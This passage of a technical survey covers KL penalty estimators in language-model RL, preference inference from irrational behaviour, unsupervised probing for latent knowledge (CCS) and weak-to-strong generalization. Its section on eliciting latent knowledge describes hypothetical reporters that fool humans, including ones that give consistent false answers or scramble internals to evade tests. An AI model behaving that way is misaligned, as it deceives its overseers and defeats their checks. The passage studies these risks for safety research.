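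They fix this by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave several reference policies the same mean actions but different variances. Policies trained with variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process needs more computation as the amount of data grows. With 15,000 data points from a running task, each round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12. On that task, however, one demonstration of 1,000 points worked as well as all 15 demonstrations.

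### How the estimate of the penalty changes training

Language models can produce too many texts for anyone to compute the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from sampled answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates for a token. If ρ = π_ref/π is the ratio of its probabilities, they are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

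K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. For the policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and a reference model that gives each 0.5, K1 is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, while K3 is 0.09 for A and 0.58 for B. Both average 0.19 under the policy, but K3 varies less.

However, training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence can give the wrong gradient. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, where training treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. In the example, the correct gradient with respect to the probability of A is 1.39, which is positive because raising that probability above 0.8 would increase the divergence.

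| Estimate and position | Average gradient in the example | Behaviour in language model training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in this example, so it pushes the policy further from the reference model. K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, gives the gradient of the forward KL for each token, which may explain why it is stable.

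Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems. At a KL weight of β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on maths and 19% on college science. Llama's gains were 16% on maths and 4% on college science. Two teams can therefore report the same KL weight but train with different penalties, which makes their results hard to compare.

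### Training with and without the penalty

Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that recommend dropping the KL penalty when training models for long reasoning because they consider it too conservative. Maths experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support this, since smaller penalty weights gave higher scores when training used fresh answers from the current policy.

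Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning the policy learns from answers generated by a version of itself several updates old. Shah and colleagues found that such training could become unstable without a KL penalty. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized it with a weight of only 0.005. They also cite Bartoldson and colleagues, who closed the gap between training with and without a penalty by regularly resetting the reference model.

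The case for keeping the penalty is stronger when the reward is learned. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus that uses no reference model. Well-tuned runs with the penalty stayed close to the reference model. Without it, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily but didn't immediately collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at a similar divergence. Limiting the size of each update much more tightly didn't prevent this.

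A checker that compares a final answer with a known solution doesn't become less accurate about that answer as the policy moves away from its starting point, so a KL penalty has less to protect against. But the checker can still accept a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that two answers with equal rewards may not be equally correct. If one of two accepted answers is wrong, a penalty that preserves the reference model's probability ratio between them can't shift probability to the right one.

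## Simplicity and confidence terms where no label marks the right answer

In some learning problems, such as those where a checker accepts wrong answers, the data don't distinguish the solution designers want from the alternatives. The added criterion then determines which solution the method learns, and it helps only if the wanted solution happens to be, for example, the simplest or the most confident.

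### Inferring what an irrational person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a link between an expert's goals and actions, such as optimal behaviour or the entropy model. But people make systematic mistakes, so a program may have to infer how someone plans as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* p as a rule that turns any reward function R into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a person's policy π if p(R) = π.

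Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit at every lunch:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | A helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Dislikes cake and gets every choice wrong | Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Wants nothing | Picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation | Picks the sweeter food | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

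All four explanations predict the same choices, so watching more lunches can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. They also cite a theorem that whatever a helper does without knowing anything about the reward, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss possible.

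*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that observing experts in varied environments can make a learned reward transfer to new ones. But varied environments don't necessarily help when the planner is unknown, since a person could make the same kind of mistake in all of them.

A natural tie-breaker is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The L1 norm used earlier is one rough measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use a much more general one, *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation.

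They argue that no pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy. Conversely, a few lines of code can turn the policy into a pair. One pair has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. A third negates that reward and has a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward. These pairs are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit the behaviour perfectly but give no information about what the person wants.

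Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and converting a policy into a planner-reward pair, or a pair into a policy, adds at most 100 bits. Every pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest. Similarly, reversing the signs of the planner and reward in any sensible pair gives a pair of similar length with exactly the opposite preferences.

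Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of each bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. Choosing one explanation therefore requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

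They offer this last step as a conjecture. It matters a lot because a typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of even 100 bits is decisive. If people do act by planning towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the true planner and reward. The prior would then favour the true pair over degenerate pairs built from it. The reversed pair is harder to exclude, because reversing two signs takes very little code. If it took three extra bits, the reversed pair would still have an eighth of the true pair's weight. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either.

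Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that "some minimal assumptions about planner and reward" will be enough to solve the problem, given plenty of data. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In the example, it might be enough to assume that people rarely choose the worst option and that sweet food tempts them.

Recent methods add assumptions of this kind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that simplicity is insufficient and proposes using behaviour on tasks with known rewards to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour. For instance, if someone reliably picks a token worth £1 over a worthless one, we can reject the planner that always picks the lower reward. This helps us infer the person's rewards from their lunch choices only if they plan in a similar way when choosing lunch.

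*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both a decision-maker's preferences and the flaws in how it acts on them. The preference estimates account for uncertainty about the flaws, but all the estimates depend on the assumed priors and planning procedure. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that the person is still learning. In one version of this assumption, the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero over time. In the other, the person's behaviour approaches the entropy model. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

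### Reading a language model's beliefs

Another way to choose among explanations of behaviour is to look at the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may be trying to win money, trusting her cards, or trying to flatter her opponent by losing, having inferred from his confidence that he has a better hand. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only if they knew what each part of it meant.

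Researchers face a similar problem when they look for a language model's beliefs in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain the correct answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) to find such answers without labels.

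CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It takes the model's activations for each and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" or all the "No" statements, so that the last word itself matters less. It then trains a *probe*, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability p that the statement is true. For each question the loss is

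loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that assigns a probability of one half to every statement would satisfy this term, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, for confidence, to exclude that solution.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
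|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

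Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. For the model UnifiedQA, adding wrong answers to other questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%, slightly more than without them.

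### Consistent answers to the wrong question

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that these results can't be due to the loss alone. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, both terms of the loss are zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such features.

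Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, for any probe and any chosen set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. This proof uses a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The second probe replaces each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one. The theorems don't establish that a simple probe can represent all these features or that training would find them, so they tested what happens in practice.

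Researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to detect whether a review was positive. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, for contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

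A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the one at the end of the statement.

Another experiment avoids this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while remaining accurate on other topics. The two other methods were less affected.

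One of those methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the data vary most. It ignores consistency, yet it tends to agree with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Emmons, who found PCA about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. CCS therefore seems to mostly find the most prominent feature in the activations, and it seems to have found the truth in the original datasets because no other feature was more prominent.

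*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. If "Banana" and "Shed" reviews form two groups, subtracting each group's average removes the difference between the groups. This can work for a feature that splits the data into clear groups, but without labels there is no direct way to check whether the most prominent remaining feature is the truth.

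Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper tests the method's limits on pairs of poems in which the better poem is defined as the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of good poetry favors mentioning the sun.

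Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on harder datasets. In one, politicians' statements had both a factual label and an unrelated political leaning, and most methods detected the leaning even when prompted about accuracy. They also varied the balance of the training data, since someone looking for malicious code may have almost only safe examples. Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, and the value judgements should get scores near the middle. The confidence term in CCS discourages such scores, because it penalizes a probability of one half even when neither answer is correct.

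No method performed reliably on any of these challenges. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or mixing an unsupervised method with training on easy labelled examples, helped only in some cases.

### Penalties on a model of human belief

A designer with a few trustworthy labels could train a model to answer easy questions and hope that it also answers hard ones honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this could fail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action. Another, the *reporter*, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

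Designers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label only the scenes they understand, and make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers throughout training. They differ when a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody could tell. Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, since it would reproduce them.

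Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a penalty to the training loss to favour the direct translator. For each penalty they propose, they look for a plausible case in which it selects the wrong reporter.

A complexity penalty favors the translator over the human simulator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 1,000, and the translator needs 50 for each layer of concepts between the predictor's and ours. With 5 layers, the translator's complexity is 250, and the penalty selects it. With 40, its complexity is 2,000, and the penalty selects the simulator. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or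 fields, the translator might need many layers to answer how many people are in a room.

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The simulator must work through its model of human beliefs to answer a question, while the translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty than the previous one, because reusing the predictor's work might always be faster if the training questions required difficult enough inference. The questions would have to be chosen carefully, though, because a problem that neither reporter can solve, such as breaking a strong code, gives the translator no advantage.

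They also consider penalizing a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculations. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while a simulator seems to need the finished video. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter has enough information to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can answer "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

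A human simulator can also evade more elaborate penalties. Designers could penalize a reporter for working with many different predictors, as a simulator would because it needs only the predicted video. But a simulator could check that it is connected to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise. Designers could instead check whether answers are consistent across many situations, but a reporter might learn to give false answers that are consistent with each other. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals that test whether a reporter helps to predict people's responses. A simulator could avoid being caught by scrambling its model of people, so that the model is hard to extract and the simulator does badly on the test.

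These counterexamples are thought experiments, so we can't use them to estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, one plausible failure is enough to reject a penalty. Canavan and colleagues provide some related evidence. They trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on harder tasks. This approach was also unreliable when the data contained distracting features, including a character's opinion.

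### Confidence against a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a measurable version of this problem. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the two models the large one recovered:

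gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would recover nothing. The supervisor's labels are therefore only a rough guide to accuracy, which is the measure of success.

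To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. The total is

(1 − α) CE(f, f_w) + α CE(f, f̂)

where f is the student's predicted probability, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. Training on this sum is the same as training towards the target (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The student can therefore stay close to its own answer, whereas ordinary training would pull it towards 0.2.

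This term is meant to override the labels, so it does more than break ties. It would be useless alone, because any confident set of answers would satisfy it. The method sets the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch count as true, which prevents the student from giving every example the same answer. An even split suits balanced data, but other data need a different threshold. In early experiments with simpler confidence terms, Burns and colleagues got poor results on highly imbalanced data or without this rebalancing.

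On 22 language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the loss made results slightly worse for smaller students, and it didn't help on every dataset. Other methods worked best on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

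The improvement nearly disappeared when the model could easily copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt that stated the supervisor's answer, much like Alice's opinion in the CCS experiments. On average, ordinary training then recovered 0.2% of the gap and the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, although the loss still helped on several tasks. Future models may be very good at predicting what people would say. The large models in the main experiments had no comparable training in predicting what small models would say, so those results may be too optimistic.

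*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later found a smaller benefit, with the confidence loss only slightly improving the large model when GPT-2 series models were used to judge harmlessness. The paper weighted this loss at just 0.2 to limit instability with small batches, so its result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

Correct labels can help a probe find the right answers, which the confidence loss can't guarantee. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained the large model on the supervisor's labels and then fitted a simple probe to its activations using correct labels. The probe's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on correct labels also worked well despite the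 distractions. Both remedies require someone who knows the right answers, a requirement that unsupervised methods try to avoid.
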